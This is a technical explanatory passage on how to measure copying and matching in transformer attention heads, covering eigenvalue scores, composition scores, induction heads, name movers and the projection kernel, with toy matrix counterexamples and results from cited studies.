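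*ReDeEP* (2024), which looks for copying heads to detect hallucinations, uses the trace instead of the eigenvalues, on the grounds that calculating eigenvalues takes too much computation in large models. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the numerator of the copying score. The identity above avoids most of that computation, since even a large model needs only a matrix of about 128 × 128 for each head. Dropping the denominator also loses information. *ReDeEP* takes a positive trace as a sign that more eigenvalues are positive than negative, but the example with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of −1 has a positive trace even though most of its eigenvalues are negative.

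*ReDeEP* calibrates the trace with a theorem that places every eigenvalue within a certain distance of a diagonal entry. That distance is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the same row. With a vocabulary of 50,000, if those entries averaged only 0.01 in absolute value, the distance would be about 500, which would usually be too large to determine an eigenvalue's sign.

### Ten heads out of twelve

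Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a one-layer attention-only model and found that 10 of its 12 heads copied significantly. They reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries of the matrices by hand.

Chance is unlikely to explain a strong bias towards positive eigenvalues. Random matrices have, on average, as many positive as negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones, and OV circuits with freshly initialised weights showed a similar distribution. For a 64 × 64 matrix of independent, normally distributed entries, the standard deviation of the score is about $1.5/64$, or 0.02, so a score of 0.2 would be far outside the range for untrained weights. However, a trained head could have positive eigenvalues for some reason other than copying.

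Elhage and colleagues caution that "copying" has no sharp boundary. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads copy something, but not individual tokens. Even in one-layer models, some heads handle words that the tokenizer splits when no space comes before them. Such a head attends from "R" back to the whole word " Ralph" and predicts "alph". In $M$, this is an off-diagonal entry, in the column for " Ralph" and the row for "alph". If all of a head's entries were one-way like this, its trace and all its eigenvalues would be zero.

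Their second reservation is that the eigenvectors of $M$ need not be at right angles, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. They say a matrix with positive eigenvalues copies "on average", and treat the score as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

### A perfect score without copying

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the problem. Let the columns stand for attended tokens A and B, in that order, and let

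$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is $(-1)(4) - (3)(-2) = 2$. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$, so they are 1 and 2, and the score is $3/3 = 1$. Yet the first column is $(-1, -2)$, so attending to A lowers A's own logit by 1.

This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular. They are $(3, 2)$ with eigenvalue 1 and $(1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 2, and the angle between them is only about 11 degrees. Token A is the vector $(1, 0)$, which equals $(3, 2) - 2(1, 1)$. Multiplying by $M$ keeps the first term the same and doubles the second, giving $(3, 2) - 4(1, 1) = (-1, -2)$, so A's diagonal entry is $-1$. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, each diagonal entry would be an average of the eigenvalues with non-negative weights, and would therefore be positive.

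Probabilities depend only on differences between logits. In the two-token example, attending to A therefore makes A more likely, because it lowers B's logit by even more than A's. We can fix this by adding a third token, C, whose logit doesn't change when the head attends to A. If the three logits start out equal, attending to A now cuts A's probability from 33% to 24%. If attending to C raises C's logit by 1 and changes no others, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is still 1.

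### Reading the diagonal and the top tokens

Two other summaries treat each token separately. One is the share of diagonal entries that are positive, and the other is the share of tokens that are among the $k$ tokens whose logits they raise most. Setting $k$ above 1 allows for a head that raises the logit of a variant of the attended token, such as a capitalised version, slightly more than that of the token itself.

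The table compares these measures on four toy heads. Each column vector lists the changes to the logits of A, B and C, and the last measure uses $k = 1$.

| Toy head | Attending to A | Attending to B | Attending to C | Eigenvalue score | Trace | Positive diagonal entries | Tokens that raise themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copier | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
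| Counterexample with C added | (−1, −2, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Always promotes B | (1, 5, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 5, 1) | 1 | 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Copies with rotation | (3, 2, −5) | (−5, 3, 2) | (2, −5, 3) | 0.60 | 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The third head has a perfect eigenvalue score and an entirely positive diagonal, but attending to A cuts A's probability from 33% to 2% because the head raises B much more than A. Only the top-$k$ measure detects this failure. The fourth head has the lowest eigenvalue score but is the most effective copier of the four. Attending to any token raises that token's probability from 33% to 73%, compared with 58% for the plain copier. Its score is low because it also raises one other token and lowers the third, which makes two of its eigenvalues complex.

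In their one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries tended strongly to be positive and that all these measures indicated copying. They considered none of them a fully robust definition, but kept the eigenvalue score because it agreed with the others and with manual inspection. The top-$k$ share is safer for labelling an individual head because it comes closest to measuring copying's effect on a prediction and shows which tokens the head fails to copy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used the same measure with the sign reversed, counting how many tokens are among the ten outputs they lower most, to identify a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to.

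Computing the top-$k$ share requires forming the columns of $M$, which the eigenvalue score avoids. One can form them in batches, and a random sample of a few thousand tokens gives a good estimate.

### Measuring copying on a running head

Because eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues measured copying from each head's output as the model ran. Their test has four steps:

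1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, drawn in the same way as for the prefix-matching score.
2. Multiply the head's output by $W_U$ to get its direct logit effect on every token.
3. Subtract the mean of these effects and set any negative results to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head raises by more than average.
4. Divide the increase for the attended tokens by the increase for all the tokens in the sample, rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over ten sequences.

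The result is the measured copying score. It measures what the head writes during a run of the model, so it is neither a weight signature nor a pattern signature. It depends on the head's attention pattern, its OV circuit and what earlier layers have written at the attended positions. That last dependence is an advantage over the eigenvalue score, because the head receives its real input and the researcher doesn't have to choose a substitute for it.

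The published recipe gives the ratio a range of 0 to 0.5 before rescaling. A simple share of the total could reach 1, so the denominator presumably counts the attended token's increase twice. On either reading, a head that doesn't favor the attended token scores well below zero. If its increases fell evenly on the 25 sampled tokens, its ratio would be about 0.04 and its final score about −0.85. Step 3 also discards all decreases, so a head that strongly lowers the attended token can get the same score as one that leaves it unchanged and raises another token. A negative score therefore shows that a head doesn't copy, but it doesn't show that the head suppresses the attended token.

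Olsson and colleagues also left the start token out of this test by mistake. In describing the test, they don't mention repeating the 25 tokens, although their definition of an induction head refers to repeated sequences. If the tokens were not repeated, an induction head had no earlier match to attend to, and the score would reflect its output for whichever tokens it attends to without a match. An OV circuit that copies nearly every token would still pass, but one that copies only some tokens might not.

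Olsson and colleagues validated the test by comparing it with the eigenvalue copying score for the heads of their small attention-only models, and they report that the two correlate well. This is useful evidence that both detect the same property, since the test uses activations and the eigenvalue score uses only weights. But the comparison covers only models without MLP layers, where the token embeddings describe fairly completely what a head reads. It doesn't establish that the scores agree in the larger models they designed the test for.

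Olsson and colleagues' examples from a 13-billion-parameter model suggest that "copying" heads can have very different copying scores. A head that repeats text literally scores 0.89. A head that attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates scores only 0.20, although its prefix-matching score is higher (0.85 against 0.75). They guess that later layers process the translation head's output further, in which case its direct effect on the logits would be only part of its contribution.

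### The copy score for name movers

*Interpretability in the Wild* uses a third kind of test, which applies the OV circuit to realistic inputs without using the head's own attention pattern. In sentences such as the one about John and Mary, three heads in GPT-2 small, called name-mover heads, attend strongly to the right name and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer. They multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$, as if the head had attended only to that position, then applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest logits.

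All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average for all heads was below 20%. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a randomly chosen token would be in the top five about 0.01% of the time, so even the average head copies at a rate well above chance.

The test's score is a percentage and can't be negative, so the researchers repeated the test with $-W_{OV}$ to find heads that write against the names they attend to. Two such heads scored 98%, compared with an average of 12%. The researchers also measured the name movers' outputs on 500 samples. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

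The score measures copying only for the tokens in the test. A head could score 95% on first names and fail on verbs or punctuation. That score would support a label like "name mover" but not a general claim that the head copies. The narrow focus also makes the test easy to adapt. Tigges and colleagues use it to follow name movers through training. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) counts how often other chosen tokens appear in the top five. The same calculation finds successor heads when the target is the next number in a sequence.

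### Raw or effective embeddings

The name-mover test starts from the residual stream after the first MLP layer, whereas Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue score starts from the raw embeddings in $W_E$. The starting point can matter more than the choice of summary, because the first MLP layer may have changed how the stream represents the token before a later head reads it.

There is good evidence that later layers in GPT-2 small get their information about a token mostly from the first MLP layer's output rather than from the token's raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues ran the model on 3,000 documents and subtracted each token's raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They call this MLP layer's output the effective embedding and use it in place of $W_E$. They compute it for each token separately,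 with attention switched off, so it contains nothing about the surrounding text.

A toy head shows how the choice can reverse a verdict. Let tokens A and B have embeddings $a$ and $b$, and let the first MLP layer add new vectors $a'$ and $b'$, with all four being unit vectors at right angles. The unembedding reads A's logit along $a$ and B's along $b$. Now let the head's OV circuit turn $a$ into $0.5a$ and $a'$ into $-a$, and do the same for $b$ and $b'$:

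- With raw embeddings, attending to either token raises its own logit by 0.5. Both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the copying score is 1.
- With the residual stream after the MLP layer, which contains $a + a'$, attending to A changes its logit by $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and B behaves in the same way. Both eigenvalues are −0.5 and the score is −1.
- With the MLP layer's output alone, each token lowers its own logit by 1, and the score is again −1.

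In the model, this head would act as a suppressor, because its input at A's position is $a + a'$, but a researcher who used raw embeddings would call it a perfect copier. Neither *Copy Suppression* nor *Interpretability in the Wild* makes this comparison on a trained head, so the example shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports only that starting from the first MLP layer "gives better results" when listing the ten tokens a head raises most. In its lists, one head tends to copy its input and another turns an object into its broader category.

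Studies that start after the first MLP layer use different vectors. McDougall and colleagues use only the MLP layer's output, while the formula in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* adds that output to the raw embedding. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses the residual stream from a real sentence, which also includes the position encoding and the output of the first layer's heads. The first two methods need no text, so they are close to weight signatures, while the third combines weights and activations.

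All of these vectors are approximations of a late head's input. McDougall and colleagues tested this on the key side of head 7 in layer 10, which reads from the same residual stream as the value side. When they kept only the part of the head's input that lay along the effective embedding of the attended token, attention to the most important tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then replaced the effective embedding with the residual stream at layer 10 from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start token, and the median fall was 0.06. This second vector includes what all the earlier MLP layers add about a token in isolation, and is probably a better starting point for scoring heads deep in a model.

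The eigenvalue score is no harder to compute with a different embedding. Each context-free version gives one vector per token, so the resulting matrix $E'$ can replace $W_E$ in the small product, which becomes $W_V (E' W_U) W_O$.

### Tied embeddings

Tied models use the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute logits, so $W_U = W_E^\top$. McCormick (2025) lists GPT-2 and Phi-4-Mini as tied, and Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 as having separate matrices.

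Tying the embedding and unembedding weights makes a high copying score easier to reach. If $e_j$ is token $j$'s embedding, the diagonal entry in a tied model is $M_{jj} = e_j^\top W_{OV}\, e_j$. This is positive whenever the vector the head writes is less than 90 degrees from the one it read. A head that passes on what it reads will therefore raise the attended token's logit.

In an untied model, such a head may not copy at all. Suppose token A's embedding points along B's unembedding direction, and B's embedding points along A's. If a head has $W_{OV} = I$, attending to A raises only B's logit and attending to B raises only A's. The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and −1, so the copying score is 0, but the same formula applied to $W_{OV}$ alone gives 1. The score from $M$ measures whether the head copies tokens, while the score from $W_{OV}$ measures whether it copies vectors in the residual stream.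 *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* uses the $W_{OV}$ score, which is the natural choice for a model that continues sequences of vectors.

Real untied models benefit from having different embedding and unembedding vectors. The direct path $W_U W_E$ predicts the next token from the current one, and Elhage and colleagues note that it helps represent common pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A tied model's direct path is symmetric, so it would give "Barack" after "Obama" the same logit as "Obama" after "Barack". It also tends to predict that the current token will repeat, because each embedding is strongly aligned with itself. The first MLP layer can correct this by moving the token's identity into other directions, which may be why GPT-2 small relies so little on its raw embeddings. With effective embeddings, the input vectors no longer match the unembedding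 vectors, so a tied model loses its built-in tendency towards a positive diagonal.

### Layer normalisation

All of layer normalisation, including its learned scale for each coordinate, can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except the step that divides each vector by its standard deviation. This step multiplies each column of $M$ by its own positive number, which is larger for tokens with shorter vectors.

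Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its diagonal entry or the order of the logits within it, so the diagonal and top-$k$ shares stay the same. The eigenvalue score can change a great deal. In the two-token counterexample, suppose that A's embedding is a quarter as long as B's, so that normalisation enlarges the first column fourfold relative to the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 3 \\ -8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

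The trace is now 0 and the determinant is 8, so the eigenvalues are about $\pm 2.83i$. The copying score falls from 1 to 0, although the head has the same weights and affects each token in the same direction as before.

Vector lengths vary systematically in trained models. McDougall and colleagues note that the unembedding vectors of function words such as "of" and "the" tend to be shorter than average in GPT-2 small. The model uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, so the embeddings of these words also tend to be shorter, and a score that ignores normalisation gives them too little weight. For heads in the first layer, normalising each embedding before computing $M$ corrects this exactly. For later heads, the right divisor depends on the whole residual stream at that position, so normalising each effective embedding is only an approximation.

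The normalisation before the unembedding is easier to handle. At each position it divides every logit by the same number, which affects neither the eigenvalue score nor the ranking of tokens. But its learned scale differs between coordinates, so it has to be folded into $W_U$ before computing either measure.

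## How the query-key weights show what a head looks for

In the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than token embeddings, so a head's full QK circuit shows directly which tokens it tends to attend to. This doesn't work for an induction head, which attends to a token because of the token before it. An earlier head supplies that information, so seeing what the induction head looks for requires the weights of both heads.

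### The term that matches tokens

In a two-layer attention-only model, let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. After the first layer, the residual stream at that position is

$$x_j = e_j + \sum_{h}\sum_{k \le j} A^{h}_{jk}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, e_k,$$

where $h$ runs over the first-layer heads. A second-layer head's attention score has $x_i$ on the query side and $x_j$ on the key side. With 12 first-layer heads, each side has 13 parts, and multiplying them out gives 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues describe each term by three things: the attention pattern that moved information on the query side, the pattern that moved it on the key side, and the matrix that compares the two.

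The simplest induction head depends on the term with the plain embedding on the query side and a previous-token head's output on the key side. Leaving out the usual scaling, this term is

$$A^{(1)}_{j,j-1}\; e_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{j-1}.$$

In terms of tokens, the comparison matrix is $W = W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$. It has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible token just before the attended position. A diagonal entry is the score a position gains when the token before it matches the current token.

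Suppose $W = 4I$, the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token, and no other term contributes. The text is S A B C A, where S is the start token, and the model has just read the second A. The position of B scores 4 because the token just before it is A, and the other four positions score 0. After the softmax, B receives 93% of the attention. If the previous-token head had instead put half its attention on the start token, B's score would be 2 and its share would fall to 65%.

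B's identity does not affect this term. Olsson and colleagues point out that the token an induction head attends to is essential to what the head writes, even though it has no effect on where the head attends.

Some induction heads use other terms. In other two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They presume it helps form a term in which information moves one position on the query side and two on the key side. An induction head with this term could also match the token before the current one.

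GPT-2 has a second route, for which Olsson and colleagues report some evidence. An earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and writes that copy's position encoding into the current position. The induction head's query weights then turn this into the encoding of the next position, and the head attends there. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the induction head's queries. GPT-2, unlike the models of Elhage and colleagues, adds position encodings to the residual stream, which makes this route possible. A head that relied only on this route could have an unremarkable $W$, so a test based on K-composition could miss it.

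### Positive eigenvalues and the QK trace

Eigenvalues can summarise $W$ as they summarise an OV circuit. If $Wv = \lambda v$ for a real vector $v$, then $v^\top W v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$, so a positive $\lambda$ means that a mix of tokens on the query side gives a positive score to the same mix on the key side. The eigenvalue copying score of $W$ is therefore 1 for a head that matches tokens with themselves and −1 for a head that avoids such matches. The usual shortcut of computing the eigenvalues from a smaller matrix also works, since $W$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $W_K^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E W_E^\top W_Q^{(2)\top}$.

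The earlier warning about eigenvectors that aren't perpendicular applies here too, and QK matrices have an additional problem. Softmax cancels any amount that a head adds equally to all the scores in a row, so two different matrices can produce exactly the same attention. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the score is 1, the maximum, even though the head doesn't favour either token. Subtracting each row's mean before computing the eigenvalues would fix this, because the matrix above becomes zero while the identity matrix keeps its score of 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that QK entries for different current tokens aren't comparable, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

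Olsson and colleagues turned the idea into a measure they call the trace of QK eigenvalues. For a given head, they:

1. measure how much each head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, averaged over an example text;
2. compute the matrix $W$ that links each earlier head to the given head;
3. add these matrices together, weighting each by the figure from step 1;
4. take the trace of the result.

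Step 1 requires running the model, so the QK trace combines a weight signature with a pattern signature. But it uses the attention patterns of the earlier heads, not that of the head being scored, so its agreement with the prefix-matching score is informative. Olsson and colleagues report that the two correlate well in their small attention-only models.

Because the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, steps 3 and 4 amount to

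$$\sum_h p_h \,\mathrm{tr}(W_h),$$

where $p_h$ is earlier head $h$'s average attention to the previous token. One strong previous-token head with $p_h = 0.9$ and a trace of 10 adds 9 to the total. Ten heads that hardly attend to the previous token, with $p_h = 0.1$ and the same trace, add 10. A high total therefore doesn't guarantee that the head has a proper previous-token head to work with.

Unlike the eigenvalue copying score, the QK trace also grows with the size of the weights. When Olsson and colleagues changed the weight decay (a training setting that shrinks weights) after about five billion tokens, the QK trace curves bent visibly, although the change was unrelated to the formation of induction heads.

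### Composition scores and their baseline

The eigenvalues show what kind of comparison two heads make together. Composition scores measure how strongly the heads connect in the first place, and there is one for each of the later head's inputs:

| Type | What the earlier head's output changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries | $\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F \,/\, \big(\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F\big)$ |
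| K-composition | the later head's keys | $\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F \,/\, \big(\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F\big)$ |
| V-composition | what the later head moves | $\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F \,/\, \big(\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}\rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F\big)$ |

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each score lies between 0 and 1.

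The singular value decomposition makes the scores easier to interpret. It splits a matrix into components, each of which reads one direction, multiplies the amount it finds by a positive number called the singular value, and writes the result along another direction. Let the later head's circuit read directions $r_a$ with singular values $s_a$, and let the earlier head write directions $w_b$ with singular values $t_b$. The square of the composition score is then

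$$\frac{\sum_{a,b} s_a^2\, t_b^2\, (r_a \cdot w_b)^2}{\sum_a s_a^2 \;\sum_b t_b^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the squared overlaps between what one head writes and what the other reads.

The formula also gives a baseline score for unrelated heads. Two randomly chosen directions in a $d$-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so unrelated heads should score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 at GPT-2 small's width of 768, regardless of head size. Elhage and colleagues subtract a similar baseline, which they estimate from random matrices of the same shapes.

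### The circularity objection and the software error

Elhage and colleagues gave the heads of a two-layer model two eigenvalue scores, one for the QK side and one for the OV circuit. Both scores were extremely positive for all the induction heads, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

They acknowledge that this could be circular, because they first picked out these heads for their unusually large K-composition, and the plot's QK score comes partly from the same K-composition term. They answer that a large product need not be positive, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV circuits. Indeed, replacing the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ with $-W_{OV}$ leaves every composition score unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of $W$, so the selection could have produced heads at either end of the QK axis.

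After publication, the group discovered that its composition scores were wrong. It had written a software library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices, partly by changing the order of multiplication. This is valid for eigenvalues and traces, but the library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where it isn't. For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

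Then $AB$ has a norm of 1 and $BA$ is zero, although all the eigenvalues of both products are zero.

For K-composition, the numerator should have been the norm of $W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}$. The library instead computed the norm of a rotated product such as $W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top}$. This product takes the directions that the later head's queries read, passes them through the earlier head's OV circuit, and reads the result with the later head's keys. It is large only if the earlier head moves the same kind of information that the later head's queries use. A previous-token head does this for an induction head, so the faulty score picked out induction circuits and filtered out most other connections.

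The original diagram showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head. The corrected figure shows more composition overall, though that connection is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices appeared with the faulty diagram, and the correction doesn't revisit it.

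The answer to the circularity objection holds despite the error, because the faulty score doesn't depend on the sign of $W_{OV}$ either. The plot is therefore independent evidence about the signs of the eigenvalues. It is less independent as evidence that the heads compare the same kind of information in queries and keys, because the faulty score already selected for such heads.

### How large singular values dominate

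Composition scores have been less useful in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) computed them for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs that included a random head.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) trace the problem to the weights $s_a^2 t_b^2$ in the formula above. Because the singular values are squared, a few directions with large singular values can determine the score even if the heads share many directions with smaller ones.

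A toy example shows how strong this effect can be. The later head's QK circuit is a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1 and 0, so its keys read the first direction strongly, the second weakly and the third not at all. Three earlier heads each write along one of these directions. The table compares the K-composition score with the subspace overlap, which here is the share of the earlier head's direction that lies in the space the later head reads.

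| Earlier head writes along | K-composition score | Subspace overlap | Change in attention score per unit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 0.995 | 1 | 10 |
| Second direction | 0.0995 | 1 | 1 |
| Third direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two composition scores are $10/\sqrt{101}$ and $1/\sqrt{101}$. The last column assumes a query of length 1 along the same direction. By the composition score, the first head is ten times as well connected as the second, but both heads have the same overlap.

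### Splitting a head into components

Merullo and colleagues responded by scoring each of a head's 64 singular components separately. Dividing by the component's norm removes its singular value, so a small component of the earlier head can score as high as a large one. The later head's singular values still affect the score.

They tested this on completing the sentence about John and Mary. In GPT-2 small, a duplicate-token head in layer 3 detects that John's name has appeared before. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to make a name-mover head in layer 9 attend less to John, so that it copies "Mary". The duplicate-token head acts on the inhibition heads through V-composition, and they act on the name mover through Q-composition.

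In each inhibition head, one or two components composed with the name mover far more than the rest. In head 6 of layer 8, the top component's composition with the name mover was five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its components.

To check that these components matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured how much more the name mover attended to Mary than to the first John. Deleting an inhibition head's best-connected component generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along its best-connected component, and found that the component carries a simple signal about position. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence,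 and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer.

The researchers used decomposed scores to recover most of the known circuit from the weights. They also found four previously unidentified heads in layers 6 and 8 with strong connections to the name mover. The weights showed that these heads were connected but not what they did, so the researchers had to run the model on text to investigate their function.

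The method didn't work for the link that defines an induction head. No component stood out between head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, and head 5 in layer 5, an induction head. A likely reason is that one number is enough to encode which of two names to avoid, but an induction head has to tell apart about 50,000 possible tokens, which takes many directions.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues take the opposite approach and compare all of a head's directions while ignoring their sizes. The output matrix $W_O$ of an earlier head writes into a subspace of $d_h$ dimensions, and the key matrix $W_K$ of a later head reads from another. The projection kernel measures the overlap between the two:

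$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by pairing the closest directions in the two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. If the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals the number of shared directions. For GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and averages 5.3 for two random subspaces.

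The kernel can safely use $W_K$ without $W_Q$ because the interchangeable versions of $W_K$ all read from the same subspace. Using $W_K$ alone would normally make a weight signature unreliable.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was large for only two K-side pairs, which linked the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and was relatively higher for many other pairs. In GPT-2 small, the highest K-side overlaps included links from known previous-token heads to induction heads. But head 7 in layer 4, which attends mainly to the current token, overlapped strongly with the keys of many later heads, so a high overlap alone doesn't show that the earlier head is a previous-token head.

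Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures broadly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is a selection effect, because choosing pairs that are extreme on at least one measure automatically lowers the correlation. But the top-ranked pairs clearly differ between the two measures, and researchers usually look only at the top-ranked pairs.

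To compare the two lists, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the pairs by each measure and checked how well each ranking identified heads with a named role. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads have such a role. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over query, key and value links. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25 in GPT-2 small. The last column is for a simpler composition score that uses $W_O$ and one input matrix instead of the full circuits.

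| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Simpler composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The kernel does best in all three models, and the standard composition score is barely better than chance in GPT-2 small. For key links alone, the kernel scores 0.451 in GPT-2 small against 0.352 for the composition score, but in Qwen2 the simpler score is slightly ahead (0.379 against 0.369).

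This test counts a pair in a measure's favour if both heads have names, even if they don't interact. Most of the names also come from a single task, so a measure would get no credit for finding real connections used in other tasks. The kernel also missed some links that earlier experiments had reported, and they were absent even from a diagram of its 30 highest-scoring pairs for each type of link.

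Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that composition scores depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In a model without normalisation, stretching the residual stream along some direction and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it to compensate would change the scores but not the model's outputs. They are right, but the projection kernel has the same problem, because stretching also changes the angles between subspaces. Rotations don't affect either measure.

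### Which number is the better guide

If the toy heads write vectors of similar length that vary equally across positions, the composition score is the better guide to function, because the first head then changes the later head's attention scores ten times as much as the second does.

Trained heads may not meet these conditions. The composition score divides by the size of the earlier head's weights, so if the second toy head wrote vectors ten times as long, it would affect attention as much as the first and still score 0.0995. A direction's effect also depends on how much its value varies across positions. Suppose the first direction has the same value at every position, while the second is 3 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Despite its large singular value, the first direction has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every attention score and softmax cancels this. The second raises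 one position's weight about twentyfold relative to any other.

Merullo and colleagues provide evidence that the directions in which a head writes most strongly can contribute little to the behaviour it is known for. With the inhibition heads intact, the difference in attention between Mary and the first John averaged 0.7. When they kept only each head's best-connected component, the difference was 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, which is the direction the head writes in most strongly, it fell to 0.04.

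A measure that discounts size, such as the projection kernel, is the better starting point for finding which heads are connected. It treats faint and strong connections alike, so it can't show how much a connection matters. That depends on the sizes of the actual vectors, which the weights alone don't give. Neither this measure nor one that counts size shows whether a later head attends to matches or avoids them, because both discard signs.

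### Matching between previous-token and induction heads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, use a signed measure called the diagonal score. They compute the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, subtract the mean of all its entries from the mean of its diagonal entries, and divide by the standard deviation of all the entries. When the overall mean is near zero, the score is approximately the trace divided by the Frobenius norm, so it is positive for a head that matches vectors with themselves and negative for one that avoids matches. For GPT-2 small, whose circuits have rank 64, the maximum is about $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

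Their second measure, the subspace matching score, compares the ten largest directions that the later head's keys read with the ten largest that the earlier head writes. The score is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so one shared direction is enough for a score of 1. Using the smallest angle also raises the score expected by chance. By a rough calculation, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.2 at a width of 768 and about 0.7 at a width of 64, the width of the group's own toy model.

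The toy model has two layers with one head each, and the group trained it to continue sequences that contain a repeated segment. Both scores jumped at around 2,000 training steps, when the model also began to copy segments longer than those in training and drawn from a different distribution of tokens. When training used only 100 different repeated segments, the model memorised them instead, and the scores developed quite differently.

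The group also counted how often a token's embedding, passed through the earlier head's OV circuit, gets its highest attention score from the same token. This is the QK equivalent of the top-$k$ share for copying. It is a safer test of matching than the eigenvalues, because adding a constant to a row doesn't change which entry is largest.

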